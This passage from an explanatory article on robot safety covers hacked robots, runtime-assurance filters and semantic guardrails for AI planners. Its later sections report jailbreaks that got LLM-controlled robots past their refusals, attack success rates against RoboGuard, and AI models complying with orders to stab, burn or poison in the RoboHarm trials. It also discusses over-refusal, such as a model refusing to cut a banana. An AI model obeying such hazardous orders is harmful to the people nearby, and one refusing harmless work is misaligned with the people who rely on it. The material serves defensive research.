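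Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot, did not check who was sending it commands. Armed forces and security teams use the robot, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in and then watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. A second flaw let an intruder join a session without the operator noticing. A third flaw, unprotected messages, let someone on the local network cut the operator off and keep control. INCIBE had already published three flaws in an earlier version in October 2025.

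| Product | What was tested | What was not established | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | One owner's token, accepted for thousands of robots | Lichtenberg does not report that Azdoufal steered anyone else's vacuum | Fixed within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware |
| Shark | Commands between vacuums the researcher owned | Whether all 673,816 that replied would have obeyed | Fixed in the cloud in July 2026, according to SharkNinja |
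| Unitree G1 EDU | The flaws on four robots, and the spread between two in one room | Spread through a larger group, or to other models | Ownership check added in July 2026; new firmware on 1 September, which Laflamme had not checked |
| Vision 60 | Version 5.5.0 of the control app | INCIBE gives no number of robots tested | No solution reported |

Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) gives the count of four Unitree robots. The firmware date comes from Modern Robotics & A.I., which still listed the Vision 60 as unrepaired on 4 December. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, and INCIBE lists no known exploitation of the Vision 60 flaw.

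How far away an attacker could be depended on where the missing check belonged. The Vision 60 lacked a check on the robot itself, so an intruder had to be on its Wi-Fi. The vacuum makers lacked one in the cloud, so distance hardly mattered, and only Amazon's regional boundaries limited the reach of the Shark certificate. Cloud checks are also easier to repair, as supporters of central control would expect, because owners don't have to install anything, but someone still has to make the repair. Tokay0 reported the Shark flaw on 1 March, SharkNinja missed its own target of 10 July, and the fix came about 20 weeks after the report. Unitree added its ownership check within about two months, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

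Unitree's repair also shows why revocation matters. The new check stops the service from handing out other people's keys, but it does not revoke those already handed out, which still worked as of Laflamme's disclosure in August. A full repair would also replace every key that might have leaked, which is slower because it requires a change on each robot.

Some of these openings probably began as conveniences. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in one year, and the company often shipped them with remote login and other developer tools enabled, according to an engineer quoted in Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. These settings give a laboratory easy access to its own robot, but they become a risk when they are left on in a robot that works among the public.

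### Counting published flaws

Four cases can't show how common such flaws are. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published weaknesses on 2 December 2026, with help from the security company VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the main figures, which use data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could act over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
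| Robot flaws that needed only a network, with no login or action by a user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgment | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The first row also covers drones and AI software. Only eight of those 1,134 records describe flaws that require physical access to the hardware, which supports the engineers' focus on network access. For AI software, 90% of records had confirmed evidence of a fix, far more than for robots. But a missing confirmation does not prove that a flaw is still open, because a company may fix a product without telling the database's maintainers.

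The figures are of little use for judging the risk from a typical robot. They count published flaws, not robots or attacks, so nobody can calculate a probability of harm from them. The Vision 60 advisory of July 2026 has three entries for one specialised robot. The Shark flaw would count as one entry at most, even though over 670,000 vacuums replied to the probe. SharkNinja questioned whether the flaw deserved an entry in the standard public list.

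Counts also depend on who looks for flaws and who reports them. In the 2019 forum discussion *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a developer who signed himself Joe argued that the main public list had few robot flaws because people hadn't submitted them. His own group had filed three that year for ROS packages. A rise in the count may therefore mean that robots are getting worse or that more people are checking them, and a manufacturer with no entries may make robots that no researcher can afford. The database is most useful for finding out which checks tend to be missing, and would be a poor guide to choosing a hospital robot.

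### When the sender has every right

Even perfect checks would let a legitimate sender give a harmful order. A pharmacist can choose the wrong patient, a remote helper can steer badly, and an AI planner with a valid certificate can send the medicine to Station 103. The checks also can't distinguish a thief using a stolen login from the login's owner.

Security engineers can address part of this problem by making permissions more specific. If the planner may send any destination, the robot will accept the switch from Station 101 to 103. But if the pharmacist's original order names Station 101 and the robot accepts changes only from the pharmacy, it can reject the switch as unauthorised without any medical information. A hospital could also require a second person's approval for rare and risky orders, such as one to enter an operating theatre. A record of who ordered what might help prevent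 repeated mistakes, though it won't prevent the first one.

Specific permissions also have drawbacks. Someone has to write them and update them as staff change wards, and each extra rule is another reason the robot might refuse a nurse who needs it. Staff who are repeatedly refused may start sharing the one login that always works, which would undo the benefit. Hospital record systems often handle this with an emergency override that anyone on duty may use but that triggers a review afterwards. The emergency-only level in Qin and colleagues' design would allow something similar for robots.

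Even very specific permissions would not keep the robot from hitting the linen trolley round the corner. Preventing that requires checking the robot's speed and surroundings, whoever sent the order.

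## The case for limits on the robot that no command can lift

Control engineers consider the robot's surroundings before they consider who sent a command. They treat every command as a proposal, whether it comes from a pharmacist, an AI planner or someone with a stolen login, and a small trusted component on the robot determines how much of it reaches the motors. A linen trolley round the corner is an obstacle whoever sent the command, so the component can prevent a collision without identifying the sender.

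Fighter aircraft already carry a device of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor understood the danger but could only shout over the radio, which the unconscious pilot could not act on. Then an automatic system named Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and saved the aircraft.

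This is an example of runtime assurance, which means monitoring an untrusted controller during operation and switching to a trusted one before the system breaks a limit. The untrusted controller can be a person or an AI model. The monitor does not depend on how that controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without proving the safety part again. This helps with a hospital robot whose AI model changes with every software update. Hobbs and colleagues add that people should still have some confidence in the controller itself.

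### Safety functions

The simplest trusted parts are safety functions, and a delivery robot might have four:

- A speed limit cuts power to the wheels if a separate sensor measures more than 1.2 m/s.
- A force limit restricts how hard an arm or a lifting platform can push.
- A zone limit slows or stops the robot when a scanner detects something inside a set area around it.
- A protective stop halts the robot automatically and lets it resume once the hazard has gone. (An emergency stop, by contrast, usually needs a person to press it.)

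Engineers keep safety functions separate from ordinary software because it is large, changes often and sometimes hangs. If the program that sets the wheel speed also checks it, one bug can break both the control and the check. A safety function therefore has its own sensor, processor and way to cut the power. It often has two channels that check each other, and the brakes engage if the channels disagree or lose power.

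The drawback of such limits is that the rules have to be simple. A scanner can trigger a stop when anything enters the area in front of the robot, but it can't distinguish a patient from a curtain. Certification determines how much proof such a function needs.

### How much floor a stop takes

A designer who sets the size of that area needs the stopping distance. For the delivery robot at 1.2 m/s, with the delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and margin of 0.2 m that Or uses, the formula gives

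1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

The 0.8 m of clear floor is therefore too little. Delay and braking take 0.75 m, so the robot would stop 5 cm short of the trolley. But it would have used up most of the margin meant for everything the formula does not cover, such as worn brakes or a trolley handle that sticks out.

The robot can slow down instead of halting. By the formula, 0.8 m is enough at 1.04 m/s, and at 0.6 m/s the robot needs only 0.46 m. A modest reduction in speed greatly shortens the distance needed because the braking term grows with the square of the speed, so an on-board limit that reduces speed will block far fewer deliveries than one that can only stop the robot.

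### An untrusted driver with a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture is a common form of runtime assurance. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots this way, describes its three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them.

The decision module has to switch early. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s that is 0.3 m from a trolley has not hit anything, but it will cover that distance before its brakes act. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish between states that break no limit and the smaller set from which the backup can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely. The switching rule uses the smaller set:

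pass the command only if, after one more control cycle, the backup could still keep the robot within its limits

Suppose the module checks every 50 ms and the backup simply brakes. The robot covers 6 cm per cycle at full speed, so the backup must take over when the trolley is 1.01 m away. At 0.95 m, the next check would come too late to preserve the full margin.

A backup can also keep driving. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot, intended for parcel delivery. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. The backups were two versions of a simple path-following program. One drove at 1.0 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s, and the slower one could recover from a wider range of positions.

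Before the robot moved, the team computed the positions and headings from which each backup would return to the path without leaving the 1 m band. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version, and the results varied with how sharply the path curved. On the robot, the module predicted where the proposed command would lead and looked up whether either backup could recover from there. The lookup took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, out of each 50 ms cycle. Because most of the computation was done in advance, the method is practical for a small on-board computer.

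Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving drive the robot. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot strayed by at most 0.41 m. Excluding the start and end of the track, as the team did, the backup stepped in about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. The team gives no results for the network driving alone, so the runs show that the backup interfered very little but not how much trouble it prevented.

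Someone must also decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may immediately cause the same danger again. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until a further condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and Jäger's robot had to be well inside its recovery region before the untrusted controller could resume. A hospital could let its robot restart on its own after a trolley moves, but require a person's approval after the third stop in a minute.

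Verifying the backup controller in advance takes the most work. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this advance verification, so even the backup can be a neural network, though the checks themselves must still be correct.

### The nearest allowed command

Simplex replaces the whole command. A safety filter changes it as little as possible, and the usual tool for this is a control barrier function, a number that measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. The number is positive while the robot is within the limit and zero at the edge. For a robot driving straight at a trolley, one choice is

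h = distance − minimum distance

The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

If the trolley is stationary, the distance shrinks at the robot's own speed, so the rate of change is −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ k × (distance − minimum distance)

With k = 1 per second, a distance of 1.5 m and a minimum of 0.5 m, the highest allowed speed is 1.0 m/s. The filter cuts a command of 1.2 m/s to 1.0 m/s, the nearest allowed value, and passes a command of 0.7 m/s unchanged. If the planner keeps sending 1.2 m/s, the robot slows as it approaches the 0.5 m minimum and never reaches it.

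Real commands have several parts, such as speed and steering, and there may be many obstacles. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_received‖², subject to every barrier condition

The solution often keeps the sideways part of a motion and removes only the part that leads towards the obstacle.

The simple model assumes an exact distance, a straight approach, no delay and a robot that changes speed instantly, which no wheeled robot does. Under this rule the robot decelerates at k × v, which is at most 1.2 m/s² when k is 1, and its brakes can deliver 1.6 m/s². With k = 2, it would have to decelerate at up to 2.4 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, so the guarantee would not hold. For this robot, k can't go above about 1.3.

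The trolley must also stay where it is. If a person 1.5 m away walks towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the same condition requires the robot to back away at 0.2 m/s, which it may be unable to do if someone is behind it.

The table compares this filter with a speed limit based on the stopping distance, with the same inputs as before:

| Distance to the trolley | Top speed by stopping distance | Top speed by barrier (k = 1, minimum 0.5 m) |
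|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 1.04 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The barrier is far more cautious here than a stopping-distance rule, partly because its minimum distance is larger. It also slows the robot gently, whereas the stopping-distance rule allows full speed until late and then relies on the brakes.

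Engineers disagree about whether Simplex or a barrier filter runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate Simplex with rapid switching, which wears out motors, and expect smooth changes from barrier filters. Jäger and colleagues object that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn a barrier filter on and off. Both problems can occur, but a barrier filter runs smoothly with clean measurements, and a sensible rule for handing back control prevents rapid switching in Simplex. Jäger and colleagues' stronger objection is that the filter's optimisation may take too long or have no solution for robots with complicated dynamics, in which case the filter needs its own fallback.

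### Filters on commands from people and AI models

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on commands from a person. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had a rigid tool on its right wrist. Two electrical switches, both disconnected from power, hung side by side on a wall, and the operator had to work one without touching the other.

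The robot first recorded the scene with its head camera. Software turned the recording into simple boxes, one around the switch to avoid and two for parts of the wall. It left out the target so that the tool could reach it. During operation, the filter checked the commanded speeds of 14 arm joints, nominally 50 times a second. It kept the tool at least 5 cm from every box and let each gap shrink by no more than 35% of the remaining distance per cycle. If the operator kept pushing at the boundary, the arm returned to its starting position and waited until the operator recalibrated and restarted it.

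The operator did six rounds from each of two standing positions, and in each round worked the target switch and then deliberately steered towards the other one.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Operator worked the target switch | 10 of 12 rounds |
| Tool touched or worked the wrong switch | 0 of 12 |
| Arm returned automatically at the boundary | 11 of 12 |
| Smallest gap in the commands sent | 50.00 mm |
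| Smallest gap according to the joint sensors | 49.04 mm |

Both failures to work the target were caused by the limits of the arm's reach. The last two rows suggest why a margin is necessary even if the filter works perfectly. The filter kept its commands on the right side of the line, but the arm lagged behind them and crossed the line by just under a millimetre. That is harmless with a 5 cm margin, but a heavier or faster robot would probably overshoot more.

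This is good evidence that such a filter can run on a real robot with a real operator. It is weaker evidence about how many accidents a filter prevents, because the team ran no hardware rounds without it. They did make that comparison in simulation, but on a different task, in which the robot pressed a button with one finger. The robot completed all nine runs safely with a more detailed version of the filter, and five of nine with unfiltered commands.

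*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which an operator steered a humanoid's hand past a box to move paper cups, then repeated the motion three times. The hand never hit the box. The filter got the box's position from printed markers, which a linen trolley doesn't usually have.

The best figures for commands from an AI model come from *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026). It puts a barrier filter behind π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The filter protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. *VLPSA* compares it with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the robot's hand from one obstacle, using 1,600 simulated episodes per method with obstacles near the target or in the way.

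| Episodes in which the robot ... | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoided collisions | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| completed the task | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| did both | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

The full-arm filter had about a third as many collisions as the older one, but it was no better at finishing tasks without a collision. In many episodes, it prevented a collision but also kept the robot from completing its delivery. That is usually the right tradeoff for a robot working among patients, but a buyer who looks only at the collision figure would miss the failed deliveries.

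Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real Franka arm that moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. The AI model supplied new motions ten times a second, and the filter corrected them 150 times a second, so it could respond to an intruding hand between the model's updates. The team reports successful demonstrations but no count of trials or failures.

Sometimes a remote helper and the robot's own software steer together. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts the safety filter after their commands merge. That seems right, since commands that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined.

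### What the guarantee depends on

Papers on filters often describe guarantees, which are mathematically valid only under certain conditions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the robot must start in a safe state, the barrier and the model of the robot's motion must be valid, a safe command must exist, and the system must meet its timing requirements. In practice, it may miss them. The control loop in the switch experiment exceeded its 20 ms period 461 times, although with no visible harm.

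A stale map is a more serious problem. A barrier filter using an old map that shows an empty corridor will allow the full 1.2 m/s until the robot hits the trolley. Liu and colleagues tested an outdated map in simulation. When the panel had moved 3 cm, the robot still pressed the button, and when the panel had turned by 5°, the finger missed the button without touching anything it shouldn't. Had the panel moved towards the hand instead, the old map could have led to a collision.

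Or's remedy is to check the command against the worst case the evidence allows. If the scanner reports 1.2 m of clear floor but could be wrong by 0.3 m, the filter should assume 0.9 m, which is too little at full speed. The allowance for error should also grow as the measurement ages. A person walking at 1.2 m/s covers 0.6 m in half a second, so a half-second-old reading of 1.5 m may mean only 0.9 m now. This protects against known uncertainty but won't help much if a sensor's error is larger than its stated uncertainty.

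Jäger and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on a wrong model of the robot. Their proof assumed that the wheels do exactly what the controller asks. In simulations with that same assumption, looking one 50 ms cycle ahead was enough, and across 4,000 runs with deliberate steering faults the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. On the real robot, which followed circular paths at about 1 m/s with similar faults, they got these results:

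| How far ahead the module looked | Largest deviation on the real robot (limit 1 m) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The first row is surprising for a system that comes with a proof. The proof assumes no wheel slip or motor lag, and the team had to find a workable look-ahead by trial. They used 0.6 s for the neural network, although only 0.75 s had kept every circular run within the limit. They suggest adding slip and motor delay to the model, which would be sounder than tuning the look-ahead.

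The stopping distance is just as sensitive. Suppose a wet floor halves the braking to 0.8 m/s² and the filter doesn't account for it. With 0.95 m of clear floor, the filter permits 1.2 m/s. The robot rolls 0.30 m before it brakes, has 0.65 m left to slow down, and hits the trolley at about 0.63 m/s, more than half its original speed.

A filter also gives no protection against hazards that nobody encoded. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the object in the gripper out of their model, collision avoidance fell from 91.2% to 76.7%, because the filter protected the arm but let the object hit things. They also name two other hazards, obstacles that the sensors never detect and objects that slip in the grip. In a hospital, a scanner near the floor may miss a drip line stretched across the corridor at waist height, or the top of a staircase. The filter also can't prevent harm that has nothing to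 do with distance, such as the right medicine reaching the wrong patient.

Finally, an intruder may be able to change the filter. In the switch experiment, the filter was software between the operator's programs and Unitree's own interface. Someone with full control of the computer running it, such as Olivier Laflamme gained on the G1 EDU, could presumably delete the filter or bypass it and send commands straight to the interface, and the limits would no longer apply.

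Separate hardware is the usual answer. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the backup and the decision module on their own chip, so that malware in the main controller can't reach them. This doesn't work if the chip is easy to break into, as a separate device can be when it has a default password like the one on SICK's safety controller. An intruder could also feed the chip false sensor readings without breaking into it, so the chip should have at least one sensor of its own.

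Isolation slows repairs, because a technician may have to visit each robot to correct a limit. That is tolerable for a few simple rules that rarely change, but it would be hard to manage for a filter whose map and obstacle models need weekly attention. This is a good reason to keep the trusted part small and put the more elaborate filter in front of it.

### Robots that freeze

People who run robots complain, with reason, that filters make the robots freeze. In one round of the switch experiment, the arm stood still for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of a box, to where the program could no longer calculate the gap properly, so the program rejected every command. Because the arm didn't move, its position didn't change, and the program kept rejecting commands for 3,069 cycles until the operator asked for a manual return. The designers had given the hold no time limit and no way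 to recover by itself. Most holds were harmless, with 148 of 158 lasting two cycles or less.

A limit that works as intended can also make a robot freeze. A robot 0.5 m wide that must keep 0.5 m from everything needs a gap of 1.5 m. If a trolley 0.6 m deep stands against one wall of a corridor 2 m wide, the gap is only 1.4 m, so the robot will wait until somebody moves the trolley, even though a porter of the same width would walk through. Wilkinson and colleagues saw something similar with their AI model. When the direct route was unsafe and a detour needed a longer plan, the model kept proposing the direct route and the filter kept blocking it.

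Better limits would partly solve the problem of stranded robots. At 0.3 m/s the stopping distance is about 0.3 m, so a rule that relaxed the clearance at low speed would let the robot creep past the trolley. The layout also affects how often the filter intervenes. In the switch experiment, the filter altered 8% of commands from one standing position and 27% from the other, where the robot was closer to the wall. But a filter picks the nearest safe command and doesn't look for a new route. When it blocks the same motion for several seconds, it should report this to the planner or the remote helper so that they can find another route. Without this report, robots will get stranded even if the design's mathematics is good.

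How many unnecessary stops are acceptable depends on the setting. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it is acceptable for lift doors to reopen for no reason fairly often, since people can take the stairs. Fighter pilots were much less tolerant, and one said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when it felt necessary, and used the results to set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. This order may have saved more lives than a stricter one, because the system can't protect pilots who have switched it off.

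Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped them trust it. The case for limits that no command can lift still holds for robots, because a pilot sits in the aircraft and would die in the crash, while a remote sender takes no such risk and may not be the person named in the login. A key switch on the robot's body that allows only a slow crawl would let a nurse free a stuck robot without giving anyone on the network the same power.

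## The case for judging what a command means

A robot can bring a patient the wrong medicine while moving at only 0.6 m/s, stopping half a metre from the bed and opening its drawer without touching anyone. Motion limits can't prevent this mistake because the danger depends on which medicine the robot delivers and who receives it.

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) makes the same point with a kettle. The tilt, flow and path of the arm are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives more examples, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. An engineer could write a rule for any one of these, but not for every combination of object, person and place.

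Researchers who take this view want robots to have a semantic guardrail, which checks what an instruction or plan means in its setting before the robot carries it out. A developer can build one by training the AI model to refuse harmful orders, giving the model written rules to apply, or having a separate program inspect each plan before it reaches the controller.

### Training the model to refuse

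Companies already train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a robot whose planner runs on such a model gets this protection without its owner writing a rule or installing anything. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave plainly worded harmful orders to a planner built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the planner rejected almost 99% of them.

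But Barez and his colleagues got around these refusals on a range of AI-controlled robots, which then did hazardous things. The refusals fail partly because this training mostly concerns text. A harmful request to a chatbot usually looks harmful, but an order to a robot may be dangerous only because of what else is in the room.

Newer models still have this problem on real hardware. In September 2026 Robocurve, a group that tests AI on physical robots, published a benchmark called RoboHarm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled pairs of robot arms and were ordered to do five hazardous tasks. The models refused on safety grounds in 22 of 300 trials. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on a single task, leaving two in the other 280 trials. If Robocurve divided the trials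 evenly, that model refused that task every time.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was also inconsistent in Robocurve's tests, according to Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*. It refused to stab a baby doll but put a can on a lit hob and a utensil in a toaster. These models seem to have learned that a few acts are wrong, but not how to recognize physical danger in general.

Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots crossed Robocurve's threshold for acceptable risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the camera images were blurred. The first figure is lower than one would expect from the refusal count, perhaps because the arms often failed at tasks they had not refused. The second is worrying for hospitals, where a camera lens can easily get smeared.

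### Giving the model written rules

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a developer places in front of every request to the model. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue against relying on a model's common sense alone, because the small, fast models that suit robots may lack it and because a shared list holds different models to the same standard. People can also read and change the list, which they can't do with a model's training.

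The team built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure whether such rules work. One part starts from injury reports collected by about 100 US hospitals. A language model turned the 338,265 reports from 2023 into short scenes, each with instructions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway before classes change, and the possible instructions are to put out warning signs or to leave without them. For another part, an image generator added hazards, such as a small child next to the robot, to photographs of homes and offices.

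For each scene, the model being tested answers whether the instruction is undesirable. Its score is the share of answers that match the correct label, which people chose by vote for many of the questions.

The rules came from the same material. A model wrote a rule to prevent each bad outcome, and a merging step added the rule to the constitution only if no existing rule covered or conflicted with it. The model then looked for exceptions to the rules. For example, Asimov's First Law, from the science fiction stories that gave the benchmark its name, forbids a robot from injuring a human, so a robot surgeon that followed it literally would refuse to operate. The amended law tells the robot to minimise harm.

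These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the main model in the study:

| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Score in normal use | Score with values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction scenarios, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

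For the last column, the team reversed the model's sense of good and bad but still required it to follow the written rules. The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. In normal use, the model with the best of these constitutions scored only about four points higher than the model with no rules, and it still got about one answer in eight wrong. The comparison also slightly overstates the gain, because the model with no rules had to answer a vaguer question. Written rules are most clearly useful for protecting against a model whose own judgment has gone bad.

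The longest constitution is roughly 50,000 words long. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review a constitution before a robot uses it, but a hospital's safety committee is unlikely to read one that long with care. The 32-rule version is about 2,000 words long and scores only two points lower on average, so it looks like a better choice. Adding amendments doesn't always help, since ten rounds of them lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

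### Refusing too much

The benchmark's score combines the errors of allowing something harmful and refusing something harmless, but hospitals need to know the rate of each. In a live test over a video call, Sermanet and colleagues' model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to cutting a hand. In another example, it refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

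Harmless orders vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small rate of false refusals adds up. Suppose a fleet receives 1,000 orders, one of them harmful, and the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The two models without constitutions scored roughly that on the injury questions. The judge would probably stop the harmful order, but it would also refuse about 100 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its refusals would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

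One remedy is to use the model's estimate of how likely a violation is. In the video test, that estimate was 0% for the banana it allowed and 92% for the hand. A hospital could let the robot proceed below one threshold, have it refuse above a higher one, and send anything in between to a pharmacist. Lowering the thresholds prevents more mistakes but delays more deliveries, so someone has to decide how many delays are acceptable to prevent one mistake.

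### How RoboGuard turns a rule into a check

RoboGuard, a design by Ravichandran and colleagues, puts the judgment in a separate program and uses formal logic for as much of the work as possible. It has a set-up stage and three steps that run while the robot works.

Before the robot starts, a designer writes a few general rules, such as "respect privacy", and describes the actions that the robot can take. For the medicine robot, the rule might be:

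keep medicine out of patients' reach

Suppose its available actions are to drive to a place, scan a staff badge and open its drawer.

The first step at run time connects the rule to the robot's surroundings. The robot keeps a map as a graph of the places it can reach, the objects and people near them, and the links between them. In this example, the map contains a corridor, Nurse Station 101 and a day room with two patients. A language model reads the rule, the list of actions and the map, and works out step by step what the rule means here. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model because everything else depends on it. The model never receives the user's request, so nobody can use the request to manipulate it.

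In the second step, the model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For the medicine rule, it might produce two constraints:

G(!open_drawer(day_room))

!open_drawer(station_101) U scan_badge(station_101)

G means "always", the exclamation mark means "not" and U means "until". The first constraint forbids the robot from ever opening its drawer in the day room. The second keeps the drawer shut at Station 101 until the robot has scanned a badge there, and requires that the scan happen. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and", so a plan must satisfy them all.

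The third step checks the plan and uses no language model. Software converts the constraints into a finite-state machine, which is a diagram of conditions and the actions that lead from one to another. The check starts in the condition "no badge scanned" and goes through the planner's proposal one action at a time:

| Proposed action | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|
| Drive to the corridor | No badge scanned |
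| Drive to Station 101 | No badge scanned |
| Open the drawer | Constraint broken |

This plan fails. If the planner had put a badge scan before the last action, the machine would have moved to "badge scanned", where opening the drawer is allowed, and the plan would have passed unchanged.

Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard follows the user's wishes as far as safety permits, but their published algorithm either passes the whole plan or replaces it with the safety constraints. A robot given only the two constraints above could satisfy them by scanning a badge and never opening the drawer. A hospital would want the system to report which constraint the plan violated, so that the planner could add the missing scan and try again.

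The team proves that whatever RoboGuard returns will satisfy the constraints, but not that the constraints capture what the designer meant. If a patient walks up to Station 101, for example, the model may write a constraint that keeps the drawer shut there too, and the nurse will have to wait. If the camera has not detected the patients in the day room, the model may write no constraint for that room.

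RoboGuard's constraints are written in a logic that cannot express time limits. To stop a robot from blocking an exit, RoboGuard's instructions suggest a constraint that requires the robot to leave eventually. A robot that blocked a fire door for an hour before leaving would comply.

### What the RoboGuard tests found

Ravichandran and colleagues tested the system with three rules: respect privacy, do not harm people and avoid hazardous areas. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful orders, including entering a dangerous area, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. They ran all 70 versions in three kinds of simulated setting, so each type of attack had 210 trials. The baseline was the same planner without the guard.

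| Type of order | Harmful plans that got through without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Weaker attack | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Stronger attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Stronger attack by someone who can see the guard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| Stronger attack by someone who can see the map and the guard's reasoning | not tested | 5.2% |

The guard was nearly as effective against attackers who knew how it worked, which is not true of many defences. But an attacker may get more than one try. If each attempt has a 2.3% chance of success, 30 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so the hospital should also limit and investigate repeated requests.

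The team then tested the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and its own graphics processor. All 35 attacks worked without the guard and none worked with it. In one trial, someone ordered the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, the guard wrote a new constraint and blocked the collision. This is encouraging, but a guard that failed 5% of the time would still stop all 35 attacks about one time in six.

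Ravichandran and colleagues rightly tested safe tasks as well, and RoboGuard blocked none of the ten, either in simulation or on the Jackal. However, a guard that wrongly refused one safe task in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time. The tasks, such as counting chairs or inspecting a plant, were also easy to recognise as safe. The test provides little evidence about harder cases, such as a hospital robot taking scalpels to an operating theatre.

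The full system stopped more attacks when the root-of-trust model reasoned before writing constraints. In the simulated office building, 4.3% of attacks got through. That rose to 12.8% when the team made the model write constraints without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when they also made its answers more random. The remaining failures came from constraints that the model wrote badly or missed. Some trials, for instance, depended on the model recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

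Each check takes one call to a language model and about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments it processes. That is practical for each new plan but not for each steering command. RoboGuard can therefore check whether the robot should go to the day room, but other software has to keep it from hitting anyone on the way.

### Newer results from Google DeepMind

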